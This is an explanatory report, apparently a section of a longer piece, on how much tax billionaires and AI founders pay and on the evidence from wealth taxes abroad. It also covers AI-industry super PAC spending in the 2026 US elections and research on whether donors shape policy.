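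- Adding state and local taxes that seem to be missing from federal records adds 3 points.

Splinter's change to the treatment of asset sales is the least convincing. The average household in the top group had $57 million of gains from these sales in its economic income. Removing the gains from income but still counting the tax on them raises the tax rate from 24% to 27%, which matches Splinter's 3-point increase. But removing the tax on them as well, at the usual 23.8%, leaves the rate at about 24%.

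The family correction is much larger. *Forbes* often credits one person with a fortune that siblings and children share. If researchers compare the whole family's income with the tax on one relative's return, the tax rate they calculate will be too low. But this matters most for inherited fortunes. Anthropic's filing lists each founder's shares separately, so a similar correction would probably barely change the founders' rates.

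The missing state taxes could matter for a Californian who sells stock, but they would matter much less for Musk, since Texas has no income tax.

Splinter also lowered the estimated tax rate for everyone else by counting Social Security and other government benefits as income and subtracting refundable tax credits from taxes. That change alone would almost close the gap, leaving the top 400 at 24% and the population at 25%. Zucman replies in *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?* that counting benefits as negative taxes lowers the rate for the working class but barely changes it for the middle class.

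Both sides find that the richest Americans pay a lower tax rate than the highest earners, but they disagree about whether it is also lower than the average person's. In the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), Splinter puts the rate at 45% for the top hundredth of one percent by income and 38% for the wealthiest. He calls the difference unsurprising because the tax system "targets income, not wealth."

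### Corporate tax, timing and gifts

Corporate tax makes up more than a third of what the top 400 pay, so it matters who bears it. A company can pass the cost on through lower wages as well as lower returns to shareholders. Balkir and colleagues assigned all of it to shareholders. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, had already questioned Zucman's claim that owners of capital get the whole benefit of corporate tax cuts.

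But assigning some of the corporate tax to workers would lower billionaires' measured tax rate. If workers bore a quarter of it, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes, the top 400's rate would fall from 24% to about 22%. The Cato Institute excludes both the corporate tax and undistributed profits, and arrives at about 41% after corrections like Splinter's. This avoids having to decide who bears the tax, but it also excludes most of the income of a founder whose company pays no dividends.

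In *US Effective Tax Rates Remain Highly Progressive, Despite Some Economists’ Claims*, McBride objects to treating those profits as personal income, since shareholders haven't received them. He also points out that the period studied includes the pandemic year of 2020, and that immediate deductions for investment mostly shift tax into later years. A business that deducts the full cost of a machine this year has nothing left to deduct for it next year.

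McBride therefore expected the low rate to be temporary. Later estimates provide little support for this, at least for listed companies in California. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) found that the state's billionaires paid 26% of the economic income from their large holdings of listed stock in tax in 2019 to 2022, and 21% in 2023 to 2025. These figures come from company filings rather than tax returns. The paper discloses that Saez gave unpaid advice on the design of California's billionaire tax.

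The top 400 also gave about 11% of their economic income to charity each year, which brings their combined taxes and gifts to 35%. With Splinter's corrections, the Cato Institute puts the combined total at 59%, and at as much as 73% with bequests. Gifts as large as those Anthropic's founders have promised would raise a donor's total much further.

Whether to count gifts depends on the question. They reduce a donor's private wealth, as a tax would, but the donor chooses the cause and the government doesn't get the money.

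### Four founders after their companies listed

Boll and colleagues reconstructed in detail the finances of four founders who may be the closest precedent for AI insiders: Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nearly all the founders' wealth is in listed shares, so the researchers could follow their sales, gifts and pay through SEC filings.

From the start of 2019 to the end of 2025, the four men's stakes rose in value by $723 billion, from $132 billion to $856 billion. They realized gains of $11.8 billion, or 1.6% of the increase. They gave away $17.4 billion of stock, mostly to foundations and donor-advised funds.

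The founders' individual income taxes came to 29.8% of the income on their tax returns. All their taxes, including their share of corporate tax, came to 19.5% of their economic income and 3.8% of the rise in their wealth. Their companies paid most of this, and the founders' own income taxes were about $5.5 billion, or 0.8% of the rise. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, the only California income tax Page and Brin owed on their Google wealth was 13 cents each on a salary of $1.

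Borrowing explains little of this. Over the seven years, Zuckerberg was the only one of the four to pledge shares as security for loans, a net $3.1 billion worth. The four avoided tax mainly by not selling shares, and most of them had no evident need to borrow. Taxing loans as income would have raised their individual income tax by about a fifth, still a very small amount compared with their gains.

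These men kept large stakes for many years after their companies went public, which supports the campaigners' worry about AI founders. But the four were chosen because they are now the richest people in California, so the group excludes founders whose companies stagnated after an IPO, or who sold early and paid the tax.

### What estates paid

Under current law, an unmarried founder who died with a $20 billion stake and left nothing to charity would owe nearly $8 billion in estate tax. But Balkir and colleagues found that when single members of the *Forbes* list died, their estates paid an average of only 6.8% of the wealth that *Forbes* had attributed to them. The estates of married members paid an average of 0.8%, because of the exemption for wealth left to a surviving spouse.

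The 6.8% is the product of three fractions. The estates reported 39% of the *Forbes* value. After deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, 45% of the reported amount was taxable, and the tax took 39% of that:

39% × 45% × 39% = 6.8%

On a $20 billion fortune, this would be about $1.4 billion. The largest loss comes at the beginning, where more than 60% of the estimated wealth is missing. The researchers attribute the gap to legal techniques for lowering an asset's official value. *Forbes* may also have overestimated some fortunes or counted shares that already belonged to a family trust.

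Listed shares that a founder owns directly are much harder to undervalue than a family company, so AI founders' estates might report a larger fraction. The founders could still use trusts and charitable gifts, however. The sample is also small, with only 55 deaths in the top group between 2010 and 2019. But these records strengthen the campaigners' case where it looked weakest, because they show that the estate tax has recovered only a small part of what the income tax misses.

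### When Sweden and Denmark ended their wealth taxes

The best evidence on how rich people respond to wealth taxes comes from countries that have changed or abolished one. Fortunes and migration also change for many other reasons, so researchers need to compare the people affected by a reform with a similar group it didn't affect, not just count rich people before and after.

Sweden unexpectedly repealed its 1.5% wealth tax in 2007. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) compared the richest 2% of households, who had owed the tax, with households in the top 20% but outside the top 10%, who had not. Emigration from the two groups had followed the same trend before the repeal. Afterwards, the richest 2% became about 30% less likely to leave. For wealthy business owners, the likelihood fell by roughly half, though that estimate is less precise.

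Those are large changes in a small number, since only about one in 500 people in Sweden's richest tenth left each year. The researchers estimate that a wealth tax one percentage point higher raises yearly departures by 0.17% of the wealthy population and lowers yearly arrivals by 0.05% of it. For every 1,000 wealthy taxpayers, the country would lose about two more a year and eventually have about 20 fewer. Many emigrants sold their Swedish homes in the year they left, which suggests that they really moved, but about 40% of emigrants were back within five years.

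As a check, the researchers also studied Denmark, which cut its top wealth tax rate from 2.2% to 1% starting in 1989 and abolished the tax in 1997. They compared the richest 1% with slightly less wealthy people and found an effect on emigration similar to Sweden's, even though the Danish tax covered business assets that Sweden exempted.

They also found that when a wealthy Swedish owner moved abroad, employment in the owner's companies fell by 33% and tax payments by 51%. Much of the decline came from companies that closed or changed their legal identity. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed companies, and most workers suffered little lasting loss of pay. Across the whole economy, the emigration caused by an extra percentage point of wealth tax reduced employment by 0.02% and investment by 0.07%.

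These results count against predictions of a mass exodus, but they also include the strongest evidence for opponents of wealth taxes. Of each extra dollar the tax should have raised, the government lost 22 cents to emigration and another 54 cents to changes in saving, investment, avoidance and evasion, leaving only 24 cents. Taxpayers therefore bore a cost of about $4.20 for each additional dollar the government gained.

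The 54 cents come from *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, an earlier study of Danish tax records by Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, which found larger effects on the very wealthy than on the moderately wealthy. The figure combines changes in real saving with avoidance. If people save less, the economy may have less to invest, but if they hide money, better enforcement could recover some of the tax.

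Norway has kept its wealth tax and raised the top rate to 1.1% in 2022. A number of rich Norwegians then moved to Switzerland, but a list of their names can't show how many would have left anyway. In Sweden, the wealth tax accounted for about a third of departures among the richest 2%. That share can't simply be applied to Norway, where the tax was rising rather than ending and Switzerland had become a well-known destination.

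Norway's experience also shows that having a wealth tax doesn't guarantee high payments. Balkir and colleagues cite research that puts the total tax rate of the richest Norwegians at roughly 20% of economic income or less, below the American figure. Many of these Norwegians hold their shares through personal companies, which can collect dividends without passing them on to the owner as taxable income. The US has penalized that arrangement since the 1930s.

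### Moves and misreporting within a country

Swiss cantons set their own wealth tax rates, so rich people can often lower their tax by moving a short distance. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared cantons that changed their rates by different amounts. A cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years.

Detailed records from two cantons help to explain this huge response:

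- People moving between cantons accounted for 24% of it.
- Rising house prices accounted for 21%.
- Saving explained only a small part of the remaining 55%.

The researchers conclude that much of the rest was evasion. Swiss banks didn't report customers' financial wealth to the tax office, so people could leave some of it off their tax returns. They had less reason to do so when the tax rate fell.

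Spain is another case of movement within one country. When other regions brought back a wealth tax and Madrid did not, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to the rest of the country, according to research cited by Boll and colleagues. But some people claimed to live in a second home in Madrid without moving there, and Spanish officials did little to check.

The best American evidence concerns state estate taxes. Until the early 2000s, a federal credit refunded most of what an estate paid to its state, so a billionaire had little tax reason to choose one state over another. Congress then phased out the credit, and some states kept an estate tax while others let theirs lapse. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson used the *Forbes* lists to compare where billionaires lived before and after the change. Boll and colleagues report that an estate tax, at an average rate of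 8.25%, reduced the number of billionaires in a state by about 35%.

That is a strong response, but the study measured only where billionaires lived, not whether they saved less or hid assets. An estate tax is also due only once, and people know about it decades in advance, so a retired billionaire has time to move to Florida. Younger billionaires responded less, perhaps because their work tied them to a place.

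### Why the responses differ

The Swiss and Swedish wealth taxes differed in what people could hide, what the law exempted and how far people had to move to escape them, so the results from the two countries are not competing estimates of the same thing.

In Sweden, banks and brokers reported customers' assets directly to the tax authority, which sent people forms already filled in. This didn't stop the very rich from hiding money abroad, but people found it much harder to casually leave assets off a tax return, as they could in Switzerland.

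Sweden's wealth tax exempted shares in unlisted companies and in small companies on a secondary list of the stock exchange, and it counted shares on the main list at only 80% of their value. As a result, the richest 2% paid an average of about 0.5% of their wealth instead of 1.5%. Senator Warren's bill would take about 2.9% from a founder with $20 billion, nearly six times that average, so the Swedish evidence doesn't show how people would respond to a tax that heavy.

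Distance affects how many people move in response to a wealth tax, because moving to the next Swiss canton may not require a new job, language or school. For each extra percentage point of wealth tax, moves within Switzerland reduce a canton's taxable wealth by about 10%. In Sweden and Denmark, where people had to leave the country to avoid the tax, the number of wealthy taxpayers fell by about 2%.

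Boll and colleagues use a simple rule to find the tax rate that raises the most revenue. If each extra percentage point of tax shrinks taxable wealth by *e* percent, that rate is 1/*e*, or 10% when *e* is 10. At 10%, one more point of tax would bring in an extra 1% of taxable wealth, but it would also shrink the tax base by a tenth, which would lose a tenth of the existing revenue and cancel the gain.

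The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends heavily on which responses are counted. Boll and colleagues use a response of 10 because they include only mobility. If the full Swiss response of 43 applied, revenue would peak at a rate of about 2.3%, below the top rate in Warren's bill and less than half the rate that Sanders and Khanna propose. At those rates, accurate reporting may matter more than keeping people from moving.

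### What carries over to listed AI shares

Much of the Swiss problem doesn't arise with listed shares, because their price and the founders' stakes are public. Since 2010, US law has also required foreign banks to report accounts that belong to Americans. An Anthropic founder would find it hard to leave 240 million shares undeclared. The Swiss estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic for this kind of wealth, though it may be a better guide to stakes in private companies such as OpenAI.

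Founders also save differently from most households. Most households save by spending less than they earn, and a wealth tax may discourage them. A founder's fortune grows mainly because the share price rises, so the main saving decision is whether to keep the shares. Jakobsen and colleagues' estimate for Danish households could easily be too high or too low for founders, who might find it harder to hide assets but easier to afford trusts and advisers, or to give shares away before the tax is due.

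Whether these owners would leave is harder to predict because there are so few of them. The Swedish study covered more than 3,500 departures by wealthy people, enough to estimate an average. Anthropic has seven founders with similar stakes, so even one departure would cut the group's taxable wealth by about a seventh, and a 2% response could not happen. Musk's stake in SpaceX is worth more than four times all seven founders' stakes together, so the effect of a tax on all eight people would depend mostly on what he did.

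Anthropic's founders have reasons to stay where they are. They are relatively young and run a company based in San Francisco. But these ties could weaken once they step back from daily work, and a wealth tax would continue for decades.

A federal tax would be much harder to escape than a state one. A founder who moves from California to Texas pays no exit tax, but American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and those who give up citizenship generally have to pay tax on their unrealized gains as if they had sold everything. This would cost a founder with a $20 billion stake about $4.8 billion, as much as eight years of payments under Warren's bill, before the 40% charge that the bill would add.

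Sweden had weaker barriers to emigration. It had no formal exit tax, although it could tax gains that emigrants realized within ten years of leaving. Emigrants still owed wealth tax on assets they kept in Sweden, but officials rarely enforced this. Norway does tax unrealized gains on shares when an owner emigrates, and tightened the rules after the recent departures. The Scandinavian results may therefore overstate how many Americans would leave to avoid a federal wealth tax, at least at similar rates.

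Even a wealth tax that nobody escaped might shrink these fortunes slowly. Boll and colleagues estimate that if California had taxed billionaires' wealth at 1% a year for many decades, that wealth would be about 15% lower today. The four founders they studied would together have around $730 billion instead of $856 billion.

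## AI money in the 2026 US elections: spending records

The best evidence for the campaigner's claim that AI money already distorts democracy comes from the November 3 congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry had no large super PAC of its own until August 2025.

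### What political groups must disclose

A super PAC is a political committee that may accept donations of any size, including from companies and unions, and use them to help or oppose a candidate. In return, it has to work independently of the candidates' own campaigns and may not donate to them, as PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Lower Costs Now?* explains. Super PACs appeared in 2010, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* let corporations spend without limit on independent political ads. A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave it money and whom it paid.

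Dark money is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors, mostly nonprofits. A nonprofit can buy ads itself or give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, had moved nearly $10 million to its super PAC by mid-2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The super PAC's filing doesn't show who gave the nonprofit that money. The rival network, Leading the Future, also has a nonprofit, called Build American AI. Its job is to run ads for the industry's legislative agenda, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

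Payments can be hard to trace as well. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the watchdog group made to the FEC in May. It accuses Leading the Future's two main super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, whose donors are public, of paying shell companies to conceal their real suppliers. Think Big paid $21.3 million to one Delaware company and American Mission paid $17.4 million to another, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the FEC has too few members to act on the complaint.

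Lobbying falls under a different law. Companies must report to Congress every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but not which officials they met.

### Who gave

Most of the money went through two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has a super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. These are the largest gifts with a known donor, plus one from Anthropic's chief executive:

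| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz, investor | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |

Stan takes the figures for Andreessen and Horowitz from filings that *Fortune* reviewed. Bot Mutiny gives the Brockmans' figures. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported Anthropic's gift in February, and Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported Amodei's in July.

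These gifts total $96 million. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's case study *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future's other donors include Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

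The networks' own fundraising totals are harder to check. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, KERA News (2026) put the amount at more than $75 million. The larger figure may include pledges or money for the nonprofit, which would not appear in the super PACs' filings. The $80 million reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) is also the group's own figure. The group doesn't name its donors, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

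Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's $20 million donation on elections, and had given the group nothing more by the end of June. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

A tax on personal wealth would not apply to Anthropic's donation, and it might not fully apply to the one from Andreessen and Horowitz. CNBC lists their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, as the donor. If the firm paid, the tax would apply to that money only through the partners' stakes in the firm.

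Meta has focused its election spending on the states. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries. Meta has AI data centers in Texas, where officials have argued over whether to regulate them. The $79 million excludes spending on state races and on California's billionaire tax.

### How large the sums were

Much of the election coverage cites a figure of $250 million, but that combines AI and cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the crypto industry's part at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with the tracker.

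The AI super PACs' $80 million was about 2% of outside spending in the 2026 elections. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* reports $3.2 billion of outside spending in general-election races and $777 million in primaries, based on filings through November 13. MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, spent about $471 million, nearly six times as much as all the AI super PACs together (Greenwood, 2026, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of…*).

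Counting Elon Musk's giving as AI money would raise the total from $79 million to more than $500 million, most of it from him. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) notes that he put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns before the midterms. Musk's political aims go far beyond AI, so trackers have good reason to leave him out of their AI totals. But he is also the richest insider of any AI listing, and the campaigner's warning is hard to discuss sensibly without him.

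At SpaceX's offering price, $445 million is worth 3.3 million shares, or 0.07% of Musk's unrestricted stake. Spending that much did not bring Musk a Republican victory. America PAC, which he founded in 2024, spent $86.7 million in 42 general-election races, and only 1% of that money backed winning candidates.

### What each side wanted

Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules that would override state laws, an approach called preemption. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Republicans in Congress tried several times to pass preemption and failed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do."

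Opponents object most to Congress canceling state laws without passing equally strong federal ones. Public First has fought such attempts and wants AI companies to accept safety and transparency duties. But Carson told CNBC that preempting state laws would be a natural part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future says it supports "strong and smart guardrails," and both networks want to protect children online. They disagree mainly about how strict federal rules must be before they replace state laws.

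The policy differences behind this spending can be narrow. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supports the final version, but it spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for the tougher one.

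### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, which implies that Public First's side spent about $13 million. Stan puts that side's spending at about $15 million. KERA News reported a total above $29 million, including other AI and technology groups.

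Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores, a supporter of the RAISE Act, but the seat went to another supporter, Micah Lasher. Lasher had cosponsored the act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. Hashim and Irwin (2026) note in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October he had also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

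Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. That may be right, but Public First was also spending heavily to promote Bores, and $13 million of friendly advertising might have helped an ordinary candidate as much. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The candidate with more AI money behind him did lose, which counts against the idea that money decides such contests.

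Leading the Future might still have considered the money well spent. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send other candidates a message. Spending records would not show it if a few of those candidates kept quiet about AI after seeing what happened to Bores.

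### The general election

Leading the Future spent more on Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina than on any other candidate in the general election. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support her, Stan reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The table lists AI groups' spending in five other races, with figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It excludes spending by crypto groups. Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that supports stricter AI rules, and Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

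| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, House District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis, Democrat |
| Colorado, House District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
| Alabama, House District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
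| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Republican Mike Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Republican Susan Collins | Troy Jackson, Democrat |

The Democrat won all five, whichever AI group had backed or opposed the Republican. Public First was on the winning side in Colorado and the losing side in Alabama.

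The 2026 results are weak evidence of a backlash against AI money, because Republican spending with no connection to AI did just as badly. The Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans, spent $221.5 million in general-election races, and only 4% of it backed winners. A Republican who took AI money and lost might easily have lost without it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, and that anger may well have helped in some places.

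### Signs of a backfire

The change in the networks' spending is better evidence. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). Sledge found that just 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the networks had realized how much the public disliked AI and data centers.

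Even a strategist who didn't fear voters might have spent most of the AI money early, because it could have more influence in primaries. The two networks accounted for about 6.5% of all outside spending in the primaries, while Leading the Future's roughly $10 million made up about 0.3% in the general election.

Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, Hashim and Irwin report. Fear of voters can't explain why the donors stopped giving. Conway let it be known that he regretted his gift, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

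In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centers, Landymore reports. Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, spends money against candidates whom Leading the Future supports, so it had an interest in the result.

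The bigger problem is that the poll told people where the money came from, which an ad may not make obvious. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Neither message is about AI, and voters who would object to AI money can't punish a candidate for taking help they don't know about.

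The industry may have gained influence despite losing competitive races. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported in primaries had won, CNBC found, though many of them probably needed little help. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's podcast that the group might back candidates in safe seats to make a few friends in Congress, since members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. If so, a group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because a small gift to a sure winner could bring more influence than millions spent on a candidate who loses.

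### Money for AI safety

Safety advocates were becoming a serious political force by the time Leading the Future's donors pulled back. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026, Axios) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million during the cycle on candidates who favor regulation. That figure overlaps with the $79 million, so the two can't be added.

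Some of the safety money came from researchers at AI companies, including OpenAI's Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he started giving because of Leading the Future. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money seemed to set most candidates' positions on crypto. "If politicians feel like they can't say anything," he told Curi, "that motivates me to step in."

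Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and nonprofit. Its supporters include union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that in October the group announced $1.2 million of spending against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed. Some Democrats complained that attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans less interested in regulation.

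The rivalry between AI donors weakens the campaigner's warning, because extra wealth from listings may fund both sides, whose spending would partly cancel out. The OpenAI revolt also weakens the warning, because insiders used their position to keep money out of politics even though many of the employees who objected presumably own shares and would gain from a listing.

Opposing spending cancels out only in part, because two networks that spend equal amounts can still decide between them which AI questions a campaign is about. The spending may also not stay balanced. Anthropic has listed its shares and OpenAI has not, so Anthropic employees who support safety rules may soon have much more to give than people at OpenAI who oppose those rules.

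### Spending before the listing

Anthropic's shares started trading sixteen days after the election, so none of this money came from its IPO. Its founders were already worth billions on paper, but Amodei gave Public First just $1 million. The donors to Leading the Future didn't need a listing to give either, since OpenAI is still private and Andreessen and Horowitz had made their fortunes years earlier.

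SpaceX did list before the election, and Musk's $445 million is the largest sum from any AI insider. But Landymore notes that Musk spent nearly as much to elect Trump in 2024, when SpaceX was private. His giving seems to depend much more on what he wants from politics than on whether he can sell SpaceX shares on an exchange.

The spending records support the campaigner's claim that AI money is already in politics, but not that it has distorted anything. The claim that it will now have "billions more" is a forecast. It is plausible in terms of capacity, because a founder with a $20 billion stake could cover everything AI super PACs spent this cycle with 0.4% of it. But the same founder could have raised that money before the listing through a loan or a private share sale, and chose not to.

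The petition's proposed tax on IPO windfalls would have collected nothing from Brockman, Andreessen or Horowitz on any OpenAI gains, because OpenAI has not had an IPO. An annual wealth tax would have applied to all three even without a listing.

### Whether both camps are one industry

Some critics think it doesn't matter which of the two networks wins. Campaign Legal Center uses the name "Big AI" for OpenAI, Anthropic, their executives and their investors. It argues that a very small group with a financial interest in AI is dominating the debate about how to regulate it and drowning out the public. On this view, Manhattan voters didn't benefit when one set of AI donors attacked Bores and another defended him, because both were trying to choose the voters' representative for them.

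The race for governor of Florida gives this argument some support. Leading the Future funded a super PAC that backed the Republican Byron Donalds, KERA News reported. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Arizona Capitol Times. Both networks wanted to be on good terms with Donalds, even though preemption is their biggest disagreement.

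The companies' interests overlap in other ways. A detailed federal safety law might suit Anthropic and OpenAI better than a smaller competitor, because they can afford the lawyers and testing it would require. Neither network proposes anything close to the freeze on AI development that protesters want, and someone who agrees with those protesters could reasonably regard both networks as opponents.

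But the argument fits some of the safety money badly. Union members and outside researchers are not part of the AI industry, even if they support the same candidates as Anthropic. The two networks also spent millions because they disagreed about duties such as disclosing dangerous incidents, which matter to the public. Some evidence also counts against the claim that the money drowns out voters. South Carolina elected the candidate who campaigned against data centers, and In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by critics of the industry, concludes that technology money largely lost.

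Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of who pays for political ads, stricter separation between super PACs and campaigns, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. These changes would cover gifts from companies such as Anthropic as well as individuals such as Brockman.

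## Does wealth shape policy, and would a tax reduce its influence?

Spending records show who gave money in 2026, but not whether the money changed any law. Political scientists have studied that question by comparing legislators' votes with what rich and poor voters wanted, and by running experiments on congressional offices and voters. Their results support some versions of the campaigner's claim much better than others.

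### Whose preferences become law

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

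Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent people favored, and about 45% of those that four in five favored. After accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, they concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence."

Average citizens could still often get what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the affluent. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the affluent and the middle class were on the same side of about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Only disagreements can show whom the government follows, so the famous result depends on a fairly small part of the data. Bashir (2015) also argued that the statistical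 test tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

The bigger problem for a debate about billionaires is that Gilens and Page used "affluent" to mean a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, which two experienced teachers could earn together. They used such households as a stand-in for the truly rich, whom ordinary surveys rarely reach, so their study can't show whether billionaire founders have more influence than other affluent people.

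*Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) comes closer to the campaigner's claim because it connects votes to donations. It compares how members of Congress voted on bills with how constituents of different incomes said they would vote. On average, members voted as their constituents wished 54% of the time. After the *Citizens United* decision in 2010, agreement with the three highest income groups rose by 2.1 percentage points, and agreement with the three lowest fell by 4.2. The shift occurred in both parties and was more than twice as large on tax and spending bills as on others. It was also larger among members who relied more on the top 1% of donors.

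Big donors might prefer politicians who already vote as rich people want. To account for this, the researchers used the deaths of 338 very large donors between 2004 and 2018, because a death takes money away from a politician for reasons unrelated to any upcoming vote. If a tenth of a politician's largest donors died, the share of funds from such donors fell by about 27%. The researchers found that politicians who relied less on these donors because of deaths moved less toward the positions of the wealthy.

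That is good but not conclusive evidence that donations change votes. The result is statistically significant only if the researchers assume that the effect of a death fades over later elections. The highest income group in their survey started at $150,000, so the study measures whether Congress sides with well-off voters, not whether a particular billionaire gets a particular law.

### Meetings with members of Congress

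Donors may get access to lawmakers even if they can't buy votes. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a liberal group called CREDO Action asked 191 House offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns. The group told a random third of the offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

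About half the offices agreed to a meeting whether or not they knew about the donations, but those that knew offered meetings with more senior people. Of the offices that knew, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others.

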